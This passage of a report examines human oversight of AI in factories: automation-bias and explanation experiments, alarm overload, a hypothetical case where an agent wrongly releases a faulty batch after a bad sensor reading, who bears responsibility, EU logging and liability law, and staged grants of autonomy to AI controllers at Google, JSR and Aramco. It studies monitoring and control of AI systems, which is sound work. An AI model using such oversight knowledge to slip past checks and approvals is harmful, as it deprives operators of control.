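Bad advice from an AI can also affect people's judgement after they stop using it. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI misclassified one type of pattern. People working alone got 4% of the patterns of that type wrong, while those with the AI got 35% wrong. After the AI was removed, its former users still got 24% wrong, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Training operators on an AI's verdicts could therefore teach them to repeat its mistakes.

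### Whether more transparency improves oversight

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on whether operators catch more of an AI's errors when they can see how it reaches its conclusions. In six of them, people judged an AI's proposals, which is close to what an operator does at the approval step. Showing these people the AI's reasons generally helped them accept correct proposals and reject wrong ones, without increasing their mental workload. The results for people who only monitored a system were unclear. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and about half involved military tasks such as controlling drones.

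The experiments closest to a process plant gave mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. When the displays showed the automation's activity beside each pump and valve, operators responded faster and reported a lower workload. In another experiment, an AI-like agent started up the whole plant, and operators could follow its work on separate displays. The extra displays did not improve awareness or goal achievement, and operators became worse at detecting deviations in the process. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may have been unable to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the new displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

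Explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues repeated their experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions. Heat maps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%, but the radiologists overruled only 50.8% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7% without heat maps. Accuracy still improved because the AI was usually right and the radiologists followed its correct verdicts more often. A plant that measured only overall accuracy would not notice that its inspectors were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

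In two experiments reported in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023), participants looked for faulty bars in images of chocolate moulds. They always saw the AI's verdict, and half the time they also saw a box around the suspected fault. The boxes made people faster, and boxes that marked the real fault helped them find it. But when a box marked an intact bar, people were more likely to miss the fault elsewhere in the mould. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the image. The AI was simulated, and Müller and colleagues placed the boxes by hand to control each type of error. On a real production line, inspectors could make the same mistake when a heat map highlights glare on one joint while another is defective.

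Written explanations may carry a greater risk. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, from the trade publication iStart, reports an experiment in which people evaluated ideas with the help of a language model. Adding a written explanation made them more likely to follow the model's recommendations to reject an idea, even when those recommendations were wrong. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* suggests one reason is that a fluent explanation can seem credible even when its reasoning is weak.

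These results are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on whether the operator can check it. The Siemens workers could look at the highlighted spot and compare it with a picture of a good board. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's healthy lung for comparison, and an operator can't check a paragraph about falling paste volumes without opening the data. This interpretation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

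### Alarm overload

Even a good explanation is useless if the operator has no time to read it. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. After a lightning storm upset the plant, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up for several hours until a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. According to the investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two to three seconds. Most of the plant's alarms had high priority, so priority did not help the operators choose between them. The displays also lacked an overview that would have shown more liquid entering part of the plant than leaving it.

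Two documents now guide the design of alarm systems in process plants: Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, and the US standard ISA-18.2. Their benchmarks for one operator are roughly as follows.

| Situation | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | About one alarm per ten minutes is acceptable, and two are the most an operator can manage |
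| After a major upset | Fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes |
| Alarm flood | Begins at ten or more alarms in ten minutes |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |

ISA-18.2 also reserves alarms for conditions that require a timely response, so a message that an AI has finished a routine check shouldn't be an alarm.

The circuit-board line in the base-rate example produces 493 alerts in 160 working hours, or about three an hour, which is well within the guideline for one operator. If she supervised twenty such lines from one control room, she would receive about one alert a minute, five times the maximum manageable rate. An AI agent that added its own notice to each alert would double that load.

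An AI could also reduce the load on operators by grouping related alarms. At Milford Haven, a system that combined the 275 alarms into a single warning about rising liquid might have helped them. But if the AI groups alarms wrongly, it can hide an important one, so the original alarms should remain available and the log should show which ones the AI suppressed.

Limiting alarms doesn't guarantee that an operator can review each one. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) argues that systems should measure how busy reviewers are and send them the cases where their attention matters most, instead of assuming that they never get tired. The paper is about cybersecurity, but a factory could apply the same idea by holding back non-urgent proposals during an alarm flood.

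### Design choices with experimental support

Showing the suspected defect next to a reference image is the best-supported choice for visual inspection, with evidence from real workers and products in the Siemens experiment. Misplaced highlights can stop people from searching further, so the display could require the operator to look at the whole board before it reveals the heat map. Müller and colleagues did not test this, but their results give a reason to try it.

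The nuclear experiments support putting information about the AI on the displays that control-room operators already use. One graph can show the oven's current temperature, the AI's target and the limit. The AI's full reasoning can stay on a separate page for operators who want to look something up.

Another option is to have operators judge a case before they see the AI's verdict. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, found that performance fell steeply when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on bad advice if they decide first and then get the AI's answer as a second opinion. This takes time, so a plant might do it for 20 randomly chosen boards a day. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the first human decision, the AI's result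 and the final decision. With these three records and the actual outcome, a plant can count how often the AI's result led operators to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct decision.

The AI can also indicate when it is unsure. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people worked with two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate. One assessed its own reliability and requested help when it predicted it would fail. In the first round, participants relied on this classifier more appropriately and reported about 34% more trust in it. Each round had only eight participants. The method also works only if the AI can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and a detector facing an unfamiliar fault may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

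Warnings that the AI makes mistakes are easy to add but have little effect on their own. In the experiment with dark and light cells, a warning reduced errors only from 35% to 32% while people were using the AI. It had a larger effect when they later worked alone, reducing errors from 24% to 15%. A plant could replace a general warning with a specific one, such as "this model has missed three unmelted joints this month", but these experiments did not test specific warnings.

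## Responsibility after a failure and the legal duty to keep records

Advocates of decision records often claim that these records make people and companies accountable for failures. A hypothetical case shows how much an investigator can learn from such a record and where other evidence is needed.

### A faulty batch that the agent cleared

Suppose the circuit-board line makes boards for electric-bicycle chargers, which the plant company assembles and sells. One afternoon the cameras flag dull joints on 12 boards in a batch of 500, and the manufacturing execution system blocks the batch. An agent checks the oven data, finds every zone within its limits, attributes the dull joints to glare and proposes releasing the batch. The shift engineer approves the release nine seconds later. Over the next four months, customers return 14 chargers, and one charger burns its owner's hand. Technicians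 cut the joints open and find solder that never fully melted.

At least five things could have gone wrong, and different parties control them. The integrator in the table is the firm that connected the AI to the plant's systems and configured it.

| What went wrong | What the investigator would find | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sensor data | An independent measurement contradicts the logged temperature | Plant company, which calibrates the probe; machine maker if the probe was defective |
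| Model error | The logged data were correct, and the agent still blames glare in a replay | Model supplier; integrator, which chose the model and wrote its instructions |
| Wrong limits | The batch met every release rule, but the rules tolerate joints that later fail | Integrator and plant company, which set and approved the rules |
| Careless approval | The screen showed clear signs of the fault, and the engineer had time to read them | Operator; plant company, which sets her workload |
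| Machine fault | The oven received the right command but never reached the temperature | Machine maker, or the plant company's maintenance team |

The investigator starts with the data, because the rest of the investigation depends on them. The log shows 245 °C in zone 5 of the oven that afternoon. Many factories regularly send a test board with its own temperature probes through the oven, and the next morning's test measured 238 °C in the same zone. So the oven's probe, whose calibration had expired three weeks earlier, was reading 7 degrees too high.

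She then replays the case with the corrected temperature of 238 °C, and the agent releases the batch in only 2 of 30 runs, compared with 29 of 30 with the original data. The model therefore reached a reasonable conclusion from a false reading. If it had released the batch in both versions, the model supplier and the integrator would have faced more questions. The limits were also sound, since they allowed a deviation of 5 °C and the true temperature was 7 °C too low. The heaters had followed their controller, so there was no separate machine fault.

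The engineer's nine-second approval looks less careless given that she had approved 40 other releases that shift. Her screen also showed "all zones within limits" and left out the expired calibration. But she could have opened the pictures of the 12 joints, and according to the log, she didn't.

The bad probe started the failure, but people could have stopped it. The integrator could have blocked the agent from using a probe with an expired calibration, or put the expiry date on the approval screen. The engineer might have recognised the fault if she had looked at the pictures. An investigator can use the record to support each of these statements, but not to calculate each party's share of the blame.

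She may also need evidence that the plant company doesn't have, such as the supplier's test results for the model or the integrator's reasons for leaving out the calibration date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates a rule that providers of AI systems classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act must agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. That rule covers few factory systems and gives the plant company no rights, so the company should write access to such evidence into its contracts before anything fails.

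### Causing harm, answering for it and being liable

People often use "responsible" for three different relations to a failure. The technician who skipped the calibration helped cause the harm. The production manager never touched the probe, but she is answerable for the harm, meaning she has to explain why the plant kept using the probe and what she will change. The company is liable if the law makes it pay the customer whose hand was burned.

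Legal liability for a failure does not always depend on who caused it or whether anyone could have prevented it. A company can be liable for a defect that nobody could have prevented, and a technician who caused a failure may owe no compensation. Decision records mainly provide evidence about causes. They make someone answerable only if another person has the authority to demand an explanation and the record shows who held which duty.

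Al-Refai and colleagues call for clear boundaries of responsibility across a system's whole life cycle, along with versioned policies and traceable tool use, because failures often emerge from interactions among models, tools and people. A typical log doesn't meet this standard, because it covers the failure itself in detail but can miss earlier decisions. For example, the decision to leave the calibration date off the screen may have been made eighteen months earlier, in a meeting that nobody logged.

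### The moral crumple zone

This imbalance matters because blame tends to fall on whoever was closest. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examines several high-profile accidents and their media coverage, and argues that people may misattribute responsibility for an action to a person who had limited control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a network of ethnographers in industry, explains that the moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

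Memex, the blog of an Observer columnist, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a control-room light suggested it was shut. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Even so, early accounts blamed the operators for misjudging the situation.

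Elish chose cases that illustrate the pattern, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs. Sometimes the nearest person is at fault. If the engineer had had ten minutes to look at a screen showing twelve obviously bad joints, it would be wrong to excuse her as a crumple zone.

Logs can make misplaced blame more likely. The charger record contains the engineer's name, the exact time she approved and the nine seconds she took, but it doesn't name the people who designed the screen and set her workload. A manager who wants a quick answer could stop at entry 4 and call the failure human error. The EU's data-protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions, and an approval log without context makes this easy to do.

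The Uber case is a good test because the car recorded so much. In March 2018 it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Cabin video showed that the safety driver had been looking away from the road. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

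The recordings helped investigators document the company's part in the crash. They also supplied the strongest evidence against the driver, the only person to face criminal charges. Detailed records can correct a false account of the causes, but prosecutors, courts and managers still decide who is held responsible.

A company that runs a plant can at least make the record fairer. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, distinguishes recording that oversight took place from showing what it involved in a specific decision. It asks whether an organisation could still show, six months later, what the person saw, which model version produced the recommendation and what other information was available. For the charger batch, the plant would need to store a copy of the approval screen, the number of proposals waiting then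 and the time the engineer had before the next one. It would also need to log who chose the release limits and the screen design, and any earlier complaint about either. These records cost little to keep, but a company may be reluctant to keep them because they expose managers and suppliers, as well as operators, to scrutiny.

### Records that also measure employees

The same entries can also be used to monitor staff. A log of overrides shows how often each engineer disagrees with the AI, how long she takes and when she is away from her screen. Suppose one engineer rejects 4 of 200 proposals and a colleague rejects 30. A manager with only these figures might think the colleague is slow or stubborn. If the outcomes show that 24 of the 30 rejections were correct, the colleague is probably either better at supervising the AI or working on a shift with more difficult products.

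Using override rates to judge staff would also damage the records. Engineers who expect criticism for disagreeing with the AI will approve more of its proposals, and the log will make it look more reliable than it is. Others may enter safe, uninformative reasons for an override. A plant that wants accurate evidence about its AI therefore has a practical reason to protect the engineers who provide it.

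In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, before it introduces technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The Works Constitution Act refers to technology intended for monitoring, but the Federal Labour Court has long applied the requirement to any system capable of monitoring, whatever the employer's purpose. The requirement clearly covers a decision record with names and times. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The Act also entitles the council to an outside expert when it has to assess AI.

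The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies, since an entry that identifies an engineer is personal data. The employer has to state a specific purpose, collect only the data that purpose requires and delete it when it is no longer needed. Data-protection authorities rarely accept employees' consent as a justification, because employees can't easily refuse. In December 2023 the French authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, partly for using data from ordinary logistics scanners to measure workers' interruptions and flag items scanned less than 1.25 seconds apart. Amazon appealed. Most decision records would also begin as data from ordinary operational equipment.

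Several safeguards can reduce the problem without removing anyone's responsibility:

- The log holds a code instead of a name, and the plant opens the key only after a serious failure, with a works council member present.
- Routine reports combine the figures for a whole shift or a larger group.
- A works agreement bans the use of override data in appraisals and limits its use in disciplinary cases.
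- The system logs everyone who looks up an individual's entries, and engineers can see their own.

Using codes instead of names offers little protection on a small line, where everyone knows who worked on Tuesday night. The ban on using the data in appraisals probably matters more. The records can also protect engineers, because an engineer who reported the faulty probe in March can prove in July that they did.

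### What EU law requires for machines and AI

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for the design of machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from a French organisation that covers occupational risks. The regulation contains three rules on records:

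- A machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not, and of changes to the software or its configuration.
- Its control system must enable a log of interventions and of the safety software versions that someone has uploaded, for five years after each upload.
- If the machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy, it must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep them for one year.

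Under the regulation, the five-year log and the one-year data serve "exclusively" to show conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An employer therefore can't cite these rules as a reason to analyse its workers' behaviour. The text doesn't settle whether a court could order a company to hand over the same data in a compensation case.

These duties fall on manufacturers, including a plant company that builds a machine for its own use. It's unclear how many AI systems count as self-evolving. A model that keeps learning in operation clearly does, but a vision model whose weights were frozen after training is a harder case.

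*Article 12* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it is sold and while it is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the firms that develop or sell the system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

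*Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias. For the charger batch, that would have been a reason to question the integrator's screen design. However, awareness is a modest goal, since general warnings helped little in the experiments described earlier.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A factory in this position would have to do the following:

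- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at the workplace

### What changed for machinery in July 2026

Regulation 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of these AI Act duties from machinery by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's first annex. Products covered by laws in Section A have to meet the Act's full requirements for high-risk AI, while only a few of its articles apply directly to products covered by laws in Section B. As a result, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 don't apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its safety role in a machine.

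The Commission must replace some of these duties through delegated acts, which are detailed rules adopted under powers from the main law. The new rules have to apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. They must also reflect Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 of the Act, which cover quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

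Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, is neither on that list nor among the articles that still apply directly to Section B products, so those duties don't carry over. The machine will have to be capable of logging, and its maker will have to keep the logs it controls. But these provisions don't require the plant company to keep logs on its own server for six months, assign trained people to oversee the AI, or inform its workers about it. The delegated acts could fill only part of this gap, because they amend an annex on how manufacturers design and build machines. National laws on workplace safety and works councils still apply, but they don't set a retention period for AI logs.

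*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an online guide to the new regulation, concludes that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". This is true of most of the manufacturers' duties, but not of the plant company's.

Many factory systems were never within the scope of these rules. The European Union now states explicitly that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The table shows how this applies to typical systems.

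| AI system | EU duty to log its decisions |
|---|---|
| Solder-joint detector, oven optimiser or root-cause agent with no safety role | None under the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation |
| Self-evolving vision system that stops a robot when a person comes near | Machinery Regulation: safety decisions for one year from January 2027; further rules for manufacturers by August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component in pressure equipment | AI Act, including Article 26, from August 2028 |
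| High-risk safety component in an electricity or water supply | AI Act, including Article 26, from December 2027 |
| AI that evaluates workers or assigns tasks according to their individual behaviour | AI Act, including Article 26, from December 2027 |

The first row covers most of the AI in this report's example factory. The software on a new oven will have to leave evidence that someone installed or changed an optimiser, but the optimiser's temperature decisions need no log. The agent that cleared the charger batch is harder to classify, because its job is quality control but its mistake led to a burned hand. A lawyer could argue that the safety exception applies, or that it doesn't because it covers only dangers from the machine the AI belongs to, not from the products that machine makes. Even a safety component is high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product needs a conformity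 assessment by an outside body.

If a plant company uses AI to rate its engineers from their override logs, that AI is probably high-risk under the last row, even though the agent the engineers supervise is not.

### Industry's and critics' views

Machine makers wanted the change. Trade associations such as Germany's VDMA had argued that two overlapping laws would force firms to assess the same component twice, and lawmakers accepted this. EUROGIP explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for its AI safety component and the complete machine. Machinery engineers also reasonably argue that one set of rules written for machines will be easier to follow, and that clearer rules could lead to safer designs.

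EUROGIP is more cautious. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, but that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts. The European Trade Union Confederation has criticised the Commission's broader omnibus programme as deregulation. On machinery, the loss of Article 26 gives the unions a specific grievance, because that article contained the duty to inform workers' representatives.

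The new arrangement is also uneven. A chemical plant's operator can have the full duties of a deployer for an AI safety component in a pressure vessel, but none for one in the robot next to it. Reducing duplicate assessments for manufacturers didn't require this difference, because Article 26 sets duties for the firms that use the AI.

### Compensation for an injured customer

Even where no law requires a log, a company may need one in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

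Suppose the customer with the burned hand sues the plant company. The directive's rules on evidence would work roughly as follows:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as the burned charger and a medical report.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court also has to protect trade secrets.
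3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the charger was defective. It does the same if the charger broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.
4. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely.
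5. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

The directive's preamble adds that a product may breach a safety rule by lacking a logging function that the law requires. This could matter if a robot injures someone and has recorded none of its safety decisions. It wouldn't help the charger's owner, because no law requires the charger or the inspection agent to keep such a log. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the company has, so it isn't a general duty to create records.

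Keeping few records probably would not protect the plant company, although a log showing an expired calibration and a nine-second approval would be unpleasant to disclose. The customer can probably win without the log, since a charger that burns its owner in normal use is close to an obvious malfunction. The company made the charger, so it is liable even if the agent made the mistake. It needs the log to recover its costs from the integrator or the model supplier under their contracts. Without evidence of who caused what, it may have to pay the whole amount itself.

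Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The cost of the scrapped batch therefore remains a matter for contracts between the companies. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, so negligence claims still depend on national law.

Retention periods fit these claims poorly.

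| Record or claim | Period |
|---|---|
| High-risk AI logs under the AI Act | At least 6 months |
| Safety-decision data under the Machinery Regulation | 1 year after collection |
| Interventions and safety software versions under the Machinery Regulation | 5 years after upload |
| Time to sue under the Product Liability Directive | 3 years after the injured person knows, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the liable company |
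| End of liability under the directive | Usually 10 years after the product went on the market; 25 for injuries that are slow to appear |

A company that deletes its logs after the legal minimum could have none left when a claim arrives in the fourth year. Text entries cost little enough to store that the company can keep them for ten years, but it should replace engineers' names with codes much earlier. After a serious failure, the company should suspend deletion of all related data, including images.

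### Medicine factories

In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 has governed medicine manufacturers' electronic records and signatures since 1997. Where it applies, companies must keep secure, time-stamped audit trails of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. A signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Companies must also have written policies that hold people accountable for what they sign. Part 11 is still in force, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2003 that it would use discretion in enforcing some of the rule's requirements, including those on audit trails.

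The European counterpart is the 2011 version of Annex 11 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). It tells companies to consider an audit trail on the basis of risk, to document the reason for each change and to review the trail regularly. When a computer system handles the release of a batch, only a Qualified Person may certify the batch. This expert has legally defined training and duties and signs by name. Companies must keep the batch documents for at least one year after the medicine expires or five years after certification, whichever is longer.

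In July 2025 the Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 and a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI, and took comments until October. Final texts may since have replaced these drafts. For critical applications, the draft Annex 22 allows only static models that always give the same output for the same input, and says that companies should not use generative AI or large language models. It would rule out an agent like the one that cleared the charger batch if releasing the batch counted as critical. Under the draft, if a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person checks its output, it should keep records of those checks and may have to review every output.

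Strict rules alone haven't made the records reliable. In 2018 guidance, the FDA reported that its inspectors were increasingly finding data integrity violations, and its warning letters describe shared passwords and deleted test results. In those cases, the records were useful mainly because inspectors had the authority to demand them and knew enough to notice what was missing.

The Qualified Person and the shift engineer both sign off on the release of a batch, and either could become a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. But the Qualified Person has the training, the documents and the legal authority to refuse, while the engineer had nine seconds, forty other releases and a screen that didn't show the calibration date. Circuit boards rarely justify the cost of a Qualified Person, but a company that wants an engineer to answer for her approvals can still give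 her the time and information to make them, and the authority to hold a batch without asking anyone.

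## How plants have widened an AI system's permissions in steps

The second claim for decision records is that they justify giving an AI wider permissions. A few companies have published accounts of how they moved an AI from advice or simulation to direct control of equipment. The best-documented cases involve cooling systems and chemical processes, which run continuously and have results engineers can measure, such as energy use. Nearly all the accounts come from companies that built or bought the AI.

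### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind developed a system for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. At first it only recommended settings, and managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). DeepMind claimed a 40% reduction in the cooling bill.

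Two years later, the AI controlled the cooling directly at several data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discards actions it has low confidence in and picks the most efficient remaining action that meets the operators' safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the choice against a second set of limits before carrying it out. Operators can end AI control at any time, and the ordinary control rules then take over.

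Google narrowed the range of settings the AI could choose when it gave the AI direct control, and accepted smaller savings as a result. Savings were 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with the 40% claimed for the AI's recommendations. These figures all come from Google and may not be strictly comparable. Still, a company can evidently move an AI up a permission step while restricting the settings it may choose. Google planned to widen the AI's range later.

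### Cooling two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of a similar system at a university and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use, from the results of those actions. DeepMind and Google ran the project with Trane, which supplies building control systems.

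Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling by default. The AI sent recommendations, but they had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. From then on, the AI controlled up to 12 settings on its own, subject to 59 limits on its actions and 24 on readings such as water temperature. If it broke a limit by more than the tolerance or found no permitted action, control automatically returned to the rule-based controller. Either team could also switch the AI off, and Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

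The developers measured the savings themselves, but more carefully than in a before-and-after comparison. For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and the rules. The developers excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Energy use was 9% lower under AI control at the university and 13% lower at the mixed-use building. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these as two field experiments, not as a broad and lasting rollout.

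The engineers also found a problem with relying on historical records. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly varied, and early versions of the AI could predict energy use well while ignoring them. The engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time, such as the number of chillers running, and checking whether the prediction changed as experts expected. These tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The engineers eventually trained the AI only on data from periods when it was in control, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

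Shadow mode has the same weakness. An AI could predict oven temperatures correctly for months without being able to predict what would happen if it slowed the belt. Good predictions in shadow mode are therefore weak evidence that the AI is ready to take control.

Faulty sensors also caused trouble. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared water pipe, where the water was not allowed to exceed 45 °F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced water at 45 °F. This was efficient, but an auditor who saw only the setting might think the AI had broken the limit. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water above the limit until the AI adjusted.

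### A distillation column in Japan

The chemical company JSR and Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, gave an AI direct control of a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional controllers couldn't cope with this part of the process, so operators had set the valves by hand. Yokogawa (2022) lists the stages of the project:

1. The AI learned to control a simulated version of the plant.
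2. Engineers checked it against past operating data, including data from periods when problems had occurred.
3. It ran on live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions.
4. It controlled the real column for 35 days in January and February 2022.

The third stage was a form of shadow mode. The AI then apparently went straight to acting alone, without a period in which people approved each action. The companies used software that saved process data automatically. They kept the existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, and prepared a response in case the AI malfunctioned. They reported that the products met the required standards and that people basically only had to monitor the column.

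JSR then sold the business, which became ENEOS Materials. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that, after almost a year of testing, the plant would formally adopt the AI. The same model kept working after modifications to the plant and through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C. The companies reported that maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. They also said they had observed no problems, which is hard to assess without a count of alarms and interventions.

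The column has a weaker fallback than the cooling projects, which had a rule-based controller ready to take over. The column's operators would presumably have to set the valves by hand again, with little recent practice.

### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa (2025) reports a larger deployment at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Several AI agents control the removal of acid gases from natural gas, a process that uses steam and a chemical solvent called amine. The agents are reinforcement-learning controllers, not language-model agents. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator, evaluated their reliability and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied.

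The companies then introduced the AI in three phases, optimising one section after another until it controlled the core process autonomously. Initial results showed 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, and much less manual intervention. Yokogawa published these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement doesn't describe the decision logs or what results the AI had to achieve before each new phase.

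### Projects that stalled

Companies have little reason to announce that they took an AI system off a production line, so public accounts are scarce. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) observes that engineering organisations often abandon AI tools that don't fit their version control, reviews and certification milestones.

The interview study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describes several stalled projects, although in software development, not plant control. In four of the 12 companies, agents could do more in experiments than the company used them for in regular work. One company evaluated code-review agents but didn't adopt them. Another used agents to search product information but avoided using them to write code for its devices, because the code was difficult to review and debug. At a third, agents that reviewed code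 reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours, but the company kept a broader automated workflow out of production.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues call this a "capability–deployment verification gap" and attribute it to two linked problems. Agents lack company knowledge, such as internal documents and proprietary programming languages, and companies can't automatically verify that an output does what they intended. People checking the results struggle more to keep up as agents produce more. The study was small and its participants came from professional networks, so it can't show how common the problem is.

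Google's operators also found that following the AI's recommendations took too much work, so Google gave the AI direct control. This was probably feasible in part because operators can measure a cooling system's energy use and temperatures continuously and return it to its old rules. It is harder to measure whether a risk assessment or a piece of software does what the company intended. The circuit-board line falls in between, since oven temperature is easy to measure but a weak joint may take months to fail.

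### How the four steps compare with published scales

Yokogawa describes three grades of AI in plant control. In the lowest grade, the AI proposes target values to operators. In the middle grade, it enters the values into a conventional controller. In the highest, it sets the valves itself. An older scale from human-factors research, best known from a 2000 paper by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, has ten levels. The table matches both scales to the four permission steps.

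| Permission step | Yokogawa's grades | Ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | None | 1: gives the person no help |
| Recommend | AI proposes target values | 2–4: offers several options or suggests one |
| Act after approval | None | 5: acts if the person approves |
| Act alone within set limits | AI enters target values, or sets valves directly | 6–9: acts unless the person objects in time, or acts first and informs the person to varying degrees |

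At level 10, the computer ignores the person entirely, so the operator couldn't override it and no permission step corresponds to it.

Yokogawa's grades describe how directly the AI controls the equipment, while the permission steps describe who decides. The commercial cooling AI and the AI at the distillation column both acted alone, but the cooling AI changed target values, which left a conventional controller between it and the valves. The column AI set the valves itself, so a mistake could reach the process more directly.

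Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues use six levels, from personal use of AI tools to agents that repair and regenerate software by themselves. The levels measure how much of the work agents do, so a company can reach a high level and still have a person check every result. The highest level in regular use was level 1 (assistants) at seven companies, level 2 (agents for bounded tasks) at four and level 3 (agents that delegate to each other) at one.

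### Permission for each action and condition

A single autonomy level for a whole system hides differences in risk between its actions. An unnecessary inspection takes a few minutes, while a wrong oven temperature can ruin a batch. A good record on inspections is also little evidence that the AI can set oven temperatures correctly. An agent may therefore be allowed to order an inspection on its own but need approval to change a temperature.

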